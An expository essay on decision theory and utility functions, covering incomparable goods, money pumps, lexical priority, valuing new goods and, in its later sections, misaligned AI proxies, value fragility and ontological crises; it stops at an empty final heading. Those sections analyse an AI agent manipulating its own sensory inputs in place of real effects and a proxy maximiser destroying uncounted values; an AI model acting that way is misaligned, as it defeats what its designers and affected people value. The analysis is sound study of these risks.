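Spending everything on pleasure scores 300 on the first function and 100 on the second. Spending everything on knowledge scores 100 and 300, and an even split scores 200 on both. Moving a dollar from one good to the other always raises one score and lowers the other, so no way of spending the $100 is better than any other. Aumann suggested that an agent may choose any option if it doesn't prefer another one, so this agent may divide the money however it likes.

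A stricter rule, E-admissibility, allows an option only if at least one function ranks it at the top. The first function ranks spending everything on pleasure highest, and the second ranks spending everything on knowledge highest, so an agent with only these two functions may not split its money. If the set also contains their average, 2 × pleasure + 2 × knowledge, every division ties for the top on that function, so the agent may split its money. Neither rule ever requires a split, and both allow the agent to buy only pleasure.

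Even this permission depends on prices. If knowledge falls to 20 cents a unit, a dollar buys five units. The first function then gives 5 for a dollar of knowledge against 3 for a dollar of pleasure, and the second gives 15 against 1. Knowledge scores higher on both, so the agent must spend everything on it. The agent is free to choose only while neither good costs more than three times as much per unit as the other.

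Adding functions with more extreme weights would widen this range, and a set with no limit on the weights would make it infinite. But Chang accepts that large enough gains usually break parity. If two careers are on a par, a large enough rise in salary can make one of them better. So when every utility function in the set is linear in quantities, incomparability delays the point at which the agent must put everything into one good, and until then the agent may do so but doesn't have to. An agent whose functions all multiply goods together will always buy some of each, but any one of those functions would have the same effect without incomparability.

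### Can a trader exploit the gaps?

Gaps in preferences seem to expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to it but together leave it worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent has an offer of a law job and has no preference between that job and a music job, even if taking the law job meant losing $100. A trader offers the music job in exchange for the law job, and the agent may accept. The trader then offers to swap back for $100. If the agent accepts this too, it has paid $100 for the offer it started with.

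An agent with many goods might swap a varied collection for a uniform one, then swap that for a varied but smaller one. At the prices above, the agent with $100 has no preference between 50 units of each good and 100 units of pleasure, or between 100 units of pleasure and 49 units of each good. So it could go from 50 units of each to 49 of each in two permitted steps.

Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), admits that this version is weak. The agent may refuse the second trade, and then the trader has merely swapped law for music. An agent that knows both offers in advance also has a reason to refuse the first. Going ahead can't lead to anything it prefers to law, and it might lead to law minus $100. Gustafsson therefore designed a series of offers in which he thinks a rational agent with gaps has to pay. The agent again starts with law, and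 accepting any offer ends the series:

1. Keep law and pay $100.
2. Keep law and pay $200.
3. Exchange law for music.
4. Exchange law for music and pay $100.

Suppose an agent has law and knows in advance that it will receive four offers. It has no preference between law and music, even if one of them comes with a payment of up to $200. It can work backwards from the fourth offer, where it might keep law or take music minus $100, since it prefers neither. It should therefore accept the third offer, which is music, because music is better than music minus $100 and no worse than law. The second offer is law minus $200, and refusing it leads to music, so the agent might do either. The first offer is law minus $100. Refusing it could leave the agent with law minus $200, which is worse, or with music, which is no better. The agent therefore accepts the first offer and pays $100, although it could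 have kept law for free by refusing all four.

Gustafsson concludes that the gaps are irrational. In his view, rationality shouldn't depend on luck, so it doesn't matter how unlikely anyone is to meet such a trader. The argument also requires what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still open, not on those the agent has already turned down.

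The standard reply denies this principle. An agent can adopt a policy of refusing any option worse than one it has passed up. If it has turned down music at the third offer, it won't accept music minus $100 at the fourth, so it keeps law. If it has turned down law minus $100 at the first offer, it won't accept law minus $200 at the second. Refusing the first offer leads to law or music without any payment, so the agent has no reason to pay. The policy also defeats the simpler pump, since an agent that has given up law for music won't buy law back at a loss.

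Broome gives a related reason for such a policy. Someone who chooses law over a career in music also rejects every less successful career in music, so she should stay in law if one of those is offered later. She may change her mind, provided she disowns her earlier choice. Chang thinks a person can create a new reason to stick with one of two options on a par by committing herself to it. Her account fits careers, which need commitment to succeed, better than choices between restaurants.

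Gustafsson rejects plans of this kind, and it does seem odd to refuse an option because of one that no longer exists. But the policy does the agent little harm. If it rules out an option for being worse than law, then by transitivity it also rules out everything worse than that option. So it never makes the agent take a worse option when a better one is available. It only settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open. The policy does have to lapse if every remaining option is worse than something the agent has passed up, which can happen after bad luck. Ignoring sunk costs is good advice because honouring them usually means giving up something one prefers, but here the agent gives up nothing it prefers. The money pump therefore shows that an agent with gaps needs to remember its past choices, but not that an agent can't have gaps.

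The policy could make the gaps seem to have no effect on behaviour. Within one series of trades, an agent that gives up law for music and then refuses to return to law at a loss behaves just like one that preferred music all along. But if the first agent starts afresh, it may keep law. The policy prevents the agent from ending up with less than it once had, but it does not promote variety. An agent that has exchanged all its paintings for kittens can keep the kittens for ever.

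### When one good outranks every amount of another

A pluralist who thinks that some goods are too important to trade may want to give them lexical priority, so that no amount of lesser pleasures can outweigh them. In the discussion that Grilo began, Michael St Jules suggested that some harms, such as unbearable suffering, might be infinitely worse than others. But lexical priority produces a more thorough collapse into a single good than the kitten budget does.

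We can write each lottery as a pair of numbers, the expected amount of the higher good followed by the expected amount of the lower good. The agent chooses the lottery with the larger first number, and uses the second only to break ties. A guaranteed million units of the lower good is (0, 1,000,000). A one-in-a-billion chance of one unit of the higher good, and otherwise nothing, is (0.000000001, 0). The agent takes the chance, and would still take it if the guaranteed amount were a trillion.

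These preferences violate continuity, since the agent prefers any chance of the higher good, however small, to the lower good for certain. No ordinary utility function can represent this agent, because no finite utility for the higher good would be high enough.

The linear agent stopped buying kittens when their price went above $5. An agent with lexical priorities would keep pursuing the higher good however much of the lower good it had to give up. The lower good affects its choice only when two plans do equally well on the higher one, and exact ties are rare. If knowledge has priority over pleasure, the agent will judge nearly every holiday only by its effect on the chance of some future discovery, because nearly every holiday has some effect, however small. The agent could avoid this by ignoring tiny probabilities, but that creates other problems.

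People who believe they give one good lexical priority over another seldom act that way. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of sudden death to get the second bar. Anyone who crosses a road to buy a candy bar has accepted such a chance. Yet Gustafsson doesn't think a trader can exploit these preferences in the usual way. He claims to have compelling money pumps for the other three axioms, but only an argument that is almost a money pump for continuity, the axiom these preferences violate. The main problem with lexical priority is that it leads the agent to neglect everything else it values.

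A pluralist can get much of what she wanted without it. Griffin described a weaker relation in which enough of one good outranks any amount of another. Suppose utility is

h + l/(l + 1)

where h is the number of units of the higher good and l the amount of the lower. The second term never reaches 1, so one unit of the higher good outranks any amount of the lower when both are certain. But a one-in-a-billion chance of it adds only 0.000000001, while a single unit of the lower good adds 0.5. These preferences satisfy continuity. If a dollar bought either one unit of the lower good or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a unit of the higher, the agent would spend about its first $31 on the lower good and everything after that on the higher. An agent with lexical priorities would spend nothing on the lower good.

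## How a new good gets a utility

The agents so far have known from the start which goods they could want, but people keep finding new ones. A hunter-gatherer who cares about hunting well and becoming chief of his clan might hear about opera for the first time. None of his goals describes opera, so it is hard to see where a utility for it could come from.

He seems to have two options, both bad. He could measure utility in a physical unit, such as the amount of pleasant sensation he gets. He could then compare opera with hunting, but he would do better to skip both and produce the sensation directly, with a drug or an electrode in his brain. Or he could accept that utility has no unit, but then any number he gives to opera looks arbitrary, and someone who can give any number to any new thing hardly seems to have a utility function.

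### Sensation as the unit

A man who values only pleasant sensation should choose the drug. If an evening at the opera gives him 10 units of sensation for $50 and the drug gives him 10 units for $1, he is in the same position as the agent who bought only kittens. He has no reason to regret his choice, because he has lost nothing he values.

Choosing a unit doesn't commit anyone to valuing only what the unit counts. We price houses in pounds without thinking that people want houses for the money. A father could value his daughter's wedding as much as a thousand units of pleasure without valuing it for the pleasure it gives him. The rate of exchange can also vary with how much of a good someone already has. A film can be the best part of someone's day without making her want to watch films all day. The hunter might demand more units of pleasure for giving up a real hunt as he spends more of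 his life on drugs.

The argument for direct stimulation therefore needs the further claim that nothing matters except sensation. Many people's concern for others is evidence against that claim. The warm feeling of helping strangers doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people helped, yet many helpers think the second thousand people matter as much as the first. The number of lives saved would be a better measure of what these helpers value, but if they valued nothing else, they would give up opera and hunting too. Replacing utility with any one physical quantity leaves a person pursuing a single good, because it omits everything else the person valued.

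### Placing opera on the old scale

Opera has no physical unit, but the hunter's preferences over gambles still constrain the number he can give it. Suppose an evening with ice cream has a utility of 0 and an evening with a fine dinner has a utility of 1. We can place an evening at the opera between them in the same way as the weekend by the sea. If he thinks the opera is exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of the dinner and a 30 per cent chance of ice cream, its utility is 0.7.

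If he prefers opera to the dinner, no gamble between the dinner and ice cream is as good as opera, so we have to put opera inside the gamble. Suppose he is indifferent between the dinner for certain and a gamble with a 25 per cent chance of opera and a 75 per cent chance of ice cream. Then 1 = 0.25 × u, so opera gets 4. If he instead likes opera less than ice cream, he might be indifferent between ice cream for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the dinner and a 20 per cent chance of opera. Then 0 = 0.8 + 0.2 × u, so opera gets −4. In all three cases, ice cream stays at 0 and the dinner stays at 1.

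Further questions can expose a mistake. Suppose an evening of campfire songs already has a utility of 0.5. If opera is worth 0.7, he should be indifferent between opera and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the dinner and a 60 per cent chance of campfire songs, since 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If he clearly prefers the gamble, his answers conflict and he has to revise one of them. So the number isn't arbitrary, though it may rest on poor information, since he may know opera only from a traveller's description. The method also depends on continuity, so it would give no number if opera had lexical priority over the dinner.

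The utility of 4 is for an outcome with one evening at the opera, so it doesn't mean that he will give up everything else for opera. To find out what a second evening would add, he has to consider an outcome with two. If one opera for certain is as good to him as an 80 per cent chance of two, and otherwise ice cream, then two operas are worth 4/0.8 = 5. The second adds only 1, so if a dinner would also still add 1, he has no reason to prefer a second opera to a dinner at the same price.

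### When the old numbers cannot stand

An old good can add more or less utility than it used to, even though every old number stays the same. Suppose the hunter assigns 7 to an evening with both the dinner and the opera. The dinner alone is still worth 1 and the opera alone 4, but the dinner adds 3 if he is also going to the opera. He had never considered an evening with both, so this doesn't contradict anything he thought before.

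Old utilities do have to change when an old description covers outcomes that someone now wants to distinguish. He may have given dinner a utility of 1 without considering how salty it would be. On reflection, he gives 1.2 to a well-seasoned dinner and 0.2 to an oversalted one. If four dinners in five are well seasoned, the average is still 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1. At a restaurant that oversalts half its dinners, the average is 0.7, so the old figure no longer applies to dinner in general.

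His tastes may also change. He used to think campfire songs as good as an even chance of the dinner or ice cream, but after hearing opera he finds them dull and would exchange them for a 20 per cent chance of the dinner and ice cream otherwise. The step in utility from ice cream to the songs used to equal the step from the songs to the dinner, and is now a quarter of it. No permitted change of scale can explain this, since they all preserve such ratios.

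He could reply that campfire songs are a different outcome for someone who knows what he is missing. Songs heard without knowing about opera then keep their old utility, and songs heard with that knowledge get a new one. As with Maurice and his fear of looking cowardly, we can test this reply against his other choices. If knowing about opera spoils the songs, he should have been willing to give up something to avoid hearing about it, at least if he expected few chances to go.

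### Goods as bundles of characteristics

The lottery method requires a new question for every new good. The economist Kelvin Lancaster wanted a theory that could predict some of the answers. He complained in 1966 that traditional consumer theory could not deal with new commodities. Even knowing all of someone's preferences among n goods, he wrote, gives no information about her preferences among n + 1 (quoted in Karni and Vierø, *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, 2013).

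Lancaster proposed that people want goods for their characteristics. Suppose the hunter values evenings for their music, story and company, and that the utility of an evening is

√music + √story + √company

Campfire songs provide one unit of music and one of company, so they are worth 1 + 1 = 2. A storyteller provides four units of story and one of company, so he is worth 2 + 1 = 3. If opera provides nine units of music, four of story and no company, it is worth 3 + 2 = 5. We can calculate this before the listener expresses any preference about opera.

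For consistency, each combination of characteristics has to keep its utility when a new good appears, since the good only adds another way to obtain those characteristics. Two evenings with the same characteristics must therefore be equally good. Someone attached to one particular campfire would deny this, unless being that campfire counted as a characteristic. The theory also works better for a new brand of tea than for opera. If an orchestra's harmonies are unlike anything the hunter has heard, they are a new characteristic, and he has to find a utility for that characteristic instead.

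Lancaster's theory also implies that buying only one good need not count as collapse. If opera provided music, story and company more cheaply than anything else, the hunter might give up campfires and storytellers and buy only opera, but he would still get everything he values.

### Finding out what one already wants

On another view, the hunter discovers the utility that his utility function already gives opera, rather than choosing one. Until then, he can assign probabilities to its possible values. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he would love opera and value it at 8, a 60 per cent chance that he would value it at 1, the same as the dinner, and a 30 per cent chance that he would hate it and value it at −2. Opera's expected utility is then 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.8, slightly less than the dinner's.

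He should probably go anyway. Suppose one visit would tell him whether he loves opera, and each evening adds to his utility independently of the others. The visit is worth 0.2 less to him than the dinner, but there is a 10 per cent chance that he will then gain 7 on every later evening. That chance is worth 0.7 per evening on average, so even one later evening would justify the visit.

On this view, his present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates he might have later, weighted by their probabilities. If he were certain that he would value opera at 8 after hearing it, he should value it at 8 now. He can average the 8 and the −2 only if they are on the same scale. He can ensure this by keeping ice cream at 0 and the dinner at 1 in every case, provided that loving opera wouldn't change how he compares ice cream with the dinner.

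There may not always be a utility to discover. For constructivists, an agent with no preference about opera has no utility for it yet. Those who think that people can know their utilities by introspection can more easily say that the hunter already has one. But even they should hesitate to say this about everything he could come to value. With a different upbringing, the same man might have become a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about abstract problems, and it would be odd to say that he had wanted to prove theorems all along without knowing it.

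Someone who loves opera from the first evening can reasonably say that he underrated it before. If he comes to love it only after ten years of training, he has learned something about opera, but his tastes have also changed, and the averaging rule doesn't apply to that change. For example, if a drug would make a man love counting blades of grass, that gives him no reason to value counting them now.

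### What carries over when awareness grows

Before the hunter heard of opera, it wasn't among the possibilities he considered, so he gave it no probability, not even a low one. Similarly, Columbus could think about drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not about finding a new continent. These discoveries add possibilities, whereas ordinary Bayesian learning rules them out. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) work out what an expected-utility maximiser can carry over from before a discovery.

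They start with the acts and consequences the agent knows about, and define a state as a full list of what each act would lead to. Two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states, and discovering a third consequence raises this to 3² = 9. Two of their axioms connect the agent's preferences before and after such a discovery. One requires the agent to keep its ranking of lotteries over the old consequences. The other requires that if two acts have the same results as each other in every new state, the agent ranks them as it did before, by their results in the old states.

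Given these axioms and the usual ones for expected utility, Karni and Vierø prove that the new utility function extends the old one, so ice cream, campfire songs and the dinner can keep their numbers. They also prove that the old states keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the hunter thinks a path over the hills has a 60 per cent chance of leading to game and a 40 per cent chance of leading nowhere. He then learns that it might lead to a town with an opera house, and gives this a 20 per cent chance. The remaining 80 per cent is split in the old ratio of three to two, which makes 48 per cent for game and 32 per cent for nothing. If he later learns that there is no such town, ordinary Bayesian updating returns him to 60 and 40.

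The axioms leave both the 20 per cent and the utility of opera to the hunter's judgement. Karni and Vierø present their theory as an advance on the consumer theory that Lancaster criticised. It does give information about the agent's new preferences, but that information concerns the old outcomes, and Lancaster wanted to predict how people react to the new ones. The rule for probabilities also assumes that the hunter learns nothing else from the discovery. If the traveller who describes the town adds that he saw no deer on the way, the hunter should lower the odds of getting game relative to getting nothing.

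The rule still holds when some of the assumptions change. Karni and Vierø later derived it for agents that have definite probabilities but don't maximise expected utility. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allowed a discovery to rule out some old states as well as add new ones.

Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, also lets the agent's descriptions of outcomes become finer or coarser, as when the hunter began to distinguish dinners by their saltiness. His rule for utilities applies only to outcomes that keep their descriptions. Their utilities can change only in scale, so the agent's attitudes to gambles among them stay the same. After a single discovery, the agent can choose its scale so that these outcomes keep their old numbers. Dietrich finds that this isn't always possible across many different contexts.

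An agent that never considers all its options together can run into this problem. Suppose it thinks about four outcomes a day:

- On Monday, the step in utility from ice cream to the dinner is twice the step from songs to opera.
- On Tuesday, the step from ice cream to the dinner equals the step from hare to venison.
- On Wednesday, the step from hare to venison equals the step from songs to opera.

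The utilities from Tuesday and Wednesday together imply that the step in utility from ice cream to the dinner equals the step from songs to opera, which contradicts Monday's utilities. But any two days share only two outcomes, and the agent can always rescale one day's utilities to match the other's on those two. A rule that compares only two contexts at a time can therefore miss an inconsistency across three.

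### A utility for the unknown

The agent in Karni and Vierø's early models always treats its list of possibilities as complete, even after earlier lists have turned out not to be. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds a consequence that means "none of the above" and gives it a utility, which is lower for an agent that fears the unknown and higher for one that finds it exciting.

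Their example is a choice between two drugs for the same illness, either of which may have unforeseen side effects. To illustrate with numbers, suppose success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. The established drug succeeds 70 per cent of the time and otherwise fails, so its expected utility is 0.7. The new drug succeeds 75 per cent of the time, fails 15 per cent of the time and has some unknown result in the other 10 per cent. If the unknown result has a utility of 0, the new drug's expected utility is 0.75 and the patient should take it, but if the unknown result has a utility of −1, that falls to 0.65 and she should take the established drug.

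Karni and Vierø consider only options that someone could carry out once the facts are known. An agent can therefore rank the two drugs, because if one of them has an unforeseen effect, that effect will be known by then. It can't rank a bet that pays out an unknown consequence in a situation where nothing unknown turns up.

A discovery can also change how much the agent thinks is left to discover. As explorers mapped the Earth, fewer unknown regions remained, but the discovery of DNA's structure raised new questions. Karni and Vierø's model allows a discovery to either lower or raise the agent's estimate of what is left, while preserving the relative probabilities of the possibilities the agent could already describe.

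The utility of the unknown can guide a choice before a discovery, but it can't replace the lottery questions afterwards. The hunter can't use excitement about unknown pleasures to work out how opera compares with dinner.

### Experiences that one can't value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people sometimes have no sound basis for answering such questions. People often approach a major personal choice by trying to imagine what each option would be like, but nobody knows what it is like to taste a durian or have a child until they have done it. If an experience's value depends on what it is like, someone who hasn't had it can't give it a value. Having a child may also change what a person cares about. Even if they could foresee everything, they would still have to decide whether to judge by their present preferences or their later ones.

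One reply is that the hunter can draw on other people's experience. If 100 people from his valley have been to the opera, and 10 loved it, 60 liked it and 30 hated it, he has some basis for the probabilities above. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended treating such choices as decisions under uncertainty about one's own utilities. Paul objects that other people's reactions may not match one's own, and that relying on them means giving up one's own perspective on how to live. The possible mismatch is a reason to hold an estimate less confidently, but not to have none. The worry about perspective is more serious for someone who values making such choices from her own perspective, though she could include that value in the outcomes.

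An experience's value also needn't depend mainly on what it feels like. For example, parents may want a child because they want that child to exist and flourish. People can also rank being eaten by a shark below an evening with ice cream without having been eaten by one.

Paul suggests that people can choose an experience partly to find out what it is like. This resembles giving the unknown a positive utility. It might be a good reason for the hunter to go to the opera once, but it is a weaker reason for him to move to a city with an opera house.

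These replies don't settle which preferences to use when the experience would change them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. If the hunter gives opera 0.7 now and would give it 4 after years of listening, equal weights on those two selves give 2.35. His choices stay consistent if he keeps the same weights, but the axioms of expected utility theory don't determine the weights. If he thinks only present preferences matter, he will use 0.7 now and 4 later. His ranking changes, but at each moment his preferences can satisfy all the axioms.

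### Goals stated in a model the agent abandons

A discovery can also remove the concepts that define an agent's existing goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its classical model of physics defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. It can no longer tell which states of the world satisfy its goal, even though it has no new good to evaluate.

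The agent could avoid this by defining its utility function over its own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this solution because people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the world, and the agent might manipulate its inputs instead of producing those effects. The hunter's electrode raises the same problem, because an agent that values a sensation has a reason to produce it directly.

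De Blanc translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The new state's utility is the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. To find the translation, he also constructs one in the opposite direction, then adjusts both until each model, through the translations, predicts the other's observations and the effects of its actions as accurately as possible. The translation has to depend on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have almost the same structure, it should match their states almost one to one.

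He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, but can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the middle position almost equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as most people would expect. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third position, the new fourth would have had a utility of 1 and the middle about a half.

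The method works only for models with a finite number of states, and de Blanc notes that it requires too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. The new utilities are consistent with the old ones in the sense that the translation computes them as averages of the old ones, so none can be higher than the highest old utility. If the dinner and ice cream were the best and worst outcomes in the hunter's old model, a translation could give opera 0.7 but never 4. The method can preserve what an agent already valued when its picture of the world changes, but an agent that discovers something better than anything it knew has to extend its scale.

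## What happens when the utility function leaves a value out

The hunter-gatherer could give opera a utility as soon as he had heard of it, but an agent that maximises a function somebody else wrote may be unable to add new goods to it. If the author forgot a good or couldn't describe it, the agent gives it no weight, however much the author cares about it. This is a second way to get a one-sided outcome, and it can ruin a future even when the author's own values are nothing like the formula that led an agent to buy only kittens.

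### Every value except boredom

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives the best-known case, an imagined mind with almost all human values except boredom, our desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind would find one excellent experience and replay it forever, as far out into space as it could reach.

The loss from leaving out boredom depends on how many good experiences there are. Suppose a million of them are about equally good, and having any one of them n times is worth √n times as much as having it once. Sharing a long future equally among them is worth a thousand times as much as spending all of it on one. A mind without boredom would value having an experience n times at n times the value of having it once. It would spend the whole future on whichever experience was best, even by a tiny margin, and lose 99.9 per cent of the achievable value. With only a hundred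 good experiences, it would lose 90 per cent.

Yudkowsky described a mind that wants the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend but doesn't care whether there is any discovery or friend. In a parallel case, a mind makes real discoveries but nobody is conscious to enjoy them, though he wasn't sure this was possible. In *Fake Utility Functions* the missing value is control over one's own life, and he thought a machine that gave people everything else they wanted could leave them worse off than dead.

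Eliezer Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as three qualities whose loss would each remove most of the future's expected value. He didn't claim that every omission would be this damaging. At least two of the three differ from ordinary items on a list of goods. Boredom determines how repeated goods add up, and many people think an experience is worth nothing unless somebody is conscious of it. If the utility function left out opera, the future would lack opera but could still contain everything else.

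Any intelligent agent has a reason to try new things, because it might otherwise miss better options. Yudkowsky argued that this wouldn't give a maximiser human boredom, because it would explore only as long as the search was likely to turn up something better. The hunter's first evening at the opera was worth having partly for what it would teach him, but a hundredth would teach him very little. A bored person wants novelty for its own sake, even when they already know what is best.

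But not everyone would call the repetitive future a mistake. For someone who thinks each parcel of resources adds its value independently of the rest, copying the best arrangement is the right choice, and a utility function that ignores repetition leaves out nothing they value. The boredom case is a warning only to people who care about repetition, which is probably most of us.

### A proxy that counts only some goods

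*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this worry. It describes the world as a list of features, and a person wants more of each one. Each feature has a lower bound, and limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The person gives a machine a proxy, a function to maximise in place of her true utility, that counts only some of the features. The machine then changes the world until the proxy is as high as the resource limit allows.

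"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the world settles into a final state, every feature the proxy utility function leaves out will be at its lower bound. Suppose one of these features were still above its bound. The machine could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy. Every feature takes resources to maintain, so this would free some resources, which the machine could use to raise a feature that the proxy does count. The proxy would then be higher, so the machine hadn't yet maximised it.

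One example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Their true utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to no more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. The system can first raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each without lowering the other two, which brings the total to 19.5. After that, it can raise them further only by lowering diversity and well-being. If it treats the two features in each pair equally, the total reaches 20, the best possible, when all four features equal 5. But the proxy is only 10 at that point and can go higher, so the system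 continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0. The total is then about 14, below the starting total of 18.

The proof assumes that lowering an uncounted feature always frees resources. This is often false over some range. A hospital that counted only operations would still have a reason to let its surgeons sleep, because exhausted surgeons perform fewer operations. It would have no reason to let them sleep longer than their work requires. Uncounted goods can therefore survive, but only as far as they help to produce the counted ones.

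### When leaving something out makes things worse

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines the model with a simpler example. There are two goods, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, neither good can fall below 0, and the limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

True utility is linear in quantities, but one good doesn't take everything, because each extra unit of a good uses up twice as much of the limit as the unit before. The best plan has equal amounts of both goods, with x and y each about 3.32 and a true utility of about 6.64.

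Now suppose the proxy is x alone. The agent ends with no y and about 4.25 units of x, so true utility is also about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started with 3 units of each good, worth 6, but a small gain if it started with 2 units of each, worth 4. Even in the second case, the agent misses most of the possible improvement. It could have raised x from 2 to 4 without reducing y, for a total of 6. Giving up both units of y after that adds only about a quarter of a unit of x.

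Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition called compactness to show when maximising a proxy is bound to turn out badly. Take any level of utility and all the states at least that good and within the cost limit, ignoring the lower bounds. Compactness requires that this set contain its boundary and be limited in extent, so that going far enough in any direction makes the world either over the cost limit or worse than the chosen level. They prove that when this holds, maximising the proxy will push true utility below any given level, provided some uncounted feature can fall far enough. In Neth's example, if y could fall to −10, the agent would let it, raising x by only about 0.07 and bringing true utility down to about −5.7.

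Neth has two objections. The first is that the theorem shows a proxy would do terrible harm if the lower bounds were low enough, and they may not be. His example satisfies compactness, yet the agent that starts with 2 units of each good still ends up better off, because y can't go below 0.

His second objection is that compactness excludes reasonable utility functions. If utility can never fall below 0, for example, then every state that the available resources allow has a utility of at least 0, and the set of those states is unbounded when the lower bounds are ignored. So compactness fails for any utility function that can't fall below some fixed value. Suppose true utility is 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all states in the same order as x + y, so the agent that maximises x makes the same mistake as before, but the theorem no longer applies.

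### Two kinds of balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, requires that in every state that is best by true utility, at least one uncounted feature is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy drives every uncounted feature to its lower bound, so when the condition holds, it can't lead to a best state. The condition fails if the proxy omits only things a maximiser of true utility would have given up anyway. For example, suppose true utility is x + 2y, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy counts only y. Maximising either function gives 5 units of y and no x, so omitting x loses no true utility. Similarly, the linear agent in the kitten example could have left mathematics out of its utility function and still bought the same things.

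Minimal Balance compares the outcome only with the best possible state, which is a high standard. Actual Balance compares it with the present state. It requires that some uncounted feature is now above its lower bound, and that every achievable state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the present one. If both are true, maximising the proxy leaves the world worse than it was. The condition holds with 3 units of each good, because the best state without y is worth 4.25 and the present one is worth 6, but it fails with 2 units of each.

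Neth applies this to a university department that measures its research by the number of papers it publishes. Counting papers may help at first, but the department eventually floods journals with variations on the same paper. Probably no number of insignificant papers would be as good as the research the department does now, and if so, Actual Balance holds.

These conditions also assume less about value than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on a ranking of states, which need not compare every pair. Someone who thinks that law and music are incomparable careers can therefore accept both conditions.

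Once we know that uncounted features end at their lower bounds, Actual Balance comes close to restating the conclusion that things will get worse. It is useful because it turns a general fear into the definite question of whether we would exchange the present world for the best achievable one without this good. The answer depends on how much the maximiser can achieve. Suppose the limit in Neth's example rises from 20 to 100 and the world starts with 3 units of each good. Maximising x now gives about 6.63, so even this agent improves on the 6 it started with. But the best state is now worth about 11.3, so the agent falls further short of it than it did when the limit was 20.

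This result, like Wei Dai's idea of giving an AI only the values that scale, depends on values being added together. If true utility were x × y, the outcome would be worth 0 whatever the limit. Yudkowsky's examples are alarming because boredom and consciousness seem closer to values that multiply the others.

### Proxies with the wrong numbers

A proxy can include every good but give some the wrong weight. Neth mentions someone who knows that two goods matter but not how much each one does, and so weights them equally. Under his original limit, suppose true utility is 2x + y and the proxy is x + y. The agent ends with equal amounts and loses about 2 per cent of the best achievable utility. Leaving out y would lose about 17 per cent, and leaving out x about 58 per cent. When each extra unit of a good uses more of the budget than the last, a rough guess at a good's weight is much better than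 leaving the good out. With fixed prices and linear utility, a wrong weight can be as bad as an omission, since it can switch the whole budget to the wrong good.

Errors about particular outcomes can be worse. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a world with finitely many states, each worth between 0 and 1. If people regard no state as perfect, a utility function that is wrong about just one state can lead a powerful enough agent to the worst state.

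In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. A utility function that gives the first three settings the same values but gives the crash a 1 is wrong about only one state in four, yet an agent that maximises it will crash the trains. The theorem proves that such a function exists, but not that anyone is likely to write it. A function that was instead wrong only in giving the second setting 0.6 rather than 0.7 would do no harm.

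The chance of a harmful error depends partly on how rare good outcomes are. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare two robots. One has an untrained controller, so it falls over and lies there. The other is extremely capable and maximises an arbitrary function of what its cameras see, which might lead it to rearrange the world beyond recognition. They prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will bring about catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. But they have in mind settings where the vast majority of outcomes are worth almost nothing. That is close to what Yudkowsky claimed, so their theorem shows what follows if value is fragile and isn't separate evidence that it is.

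### Who faces the problem

All these cases go wrong because the utility function omits or misstates something. An agent that maximised x + y under Neth's limit would end up with equal amounts of both goods, so his example does not support the idea that maximising by itself reduces many values to one.

But this is little help to people who can't write down all their values. Neth says they face a dilemma. A broad utility function, which includes everything that matters, is too complicated to write down and use. A narrow one, such as income or the number of papers published, is usable but will do harm if someone maximises it hard enough.

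An agent can obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and still leave a value out, because the axioms guarantee only that it maximises some utility function, which might be the number of paperclips. A person acting for herself is in a better position, because she can consult her preferences about each choice without writing a formula. She risks leaving a value out when she hands decisions to a machine or an institution, or when she follows a rule such as "maximise income" instead of her own judgement.

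### Stopping in time

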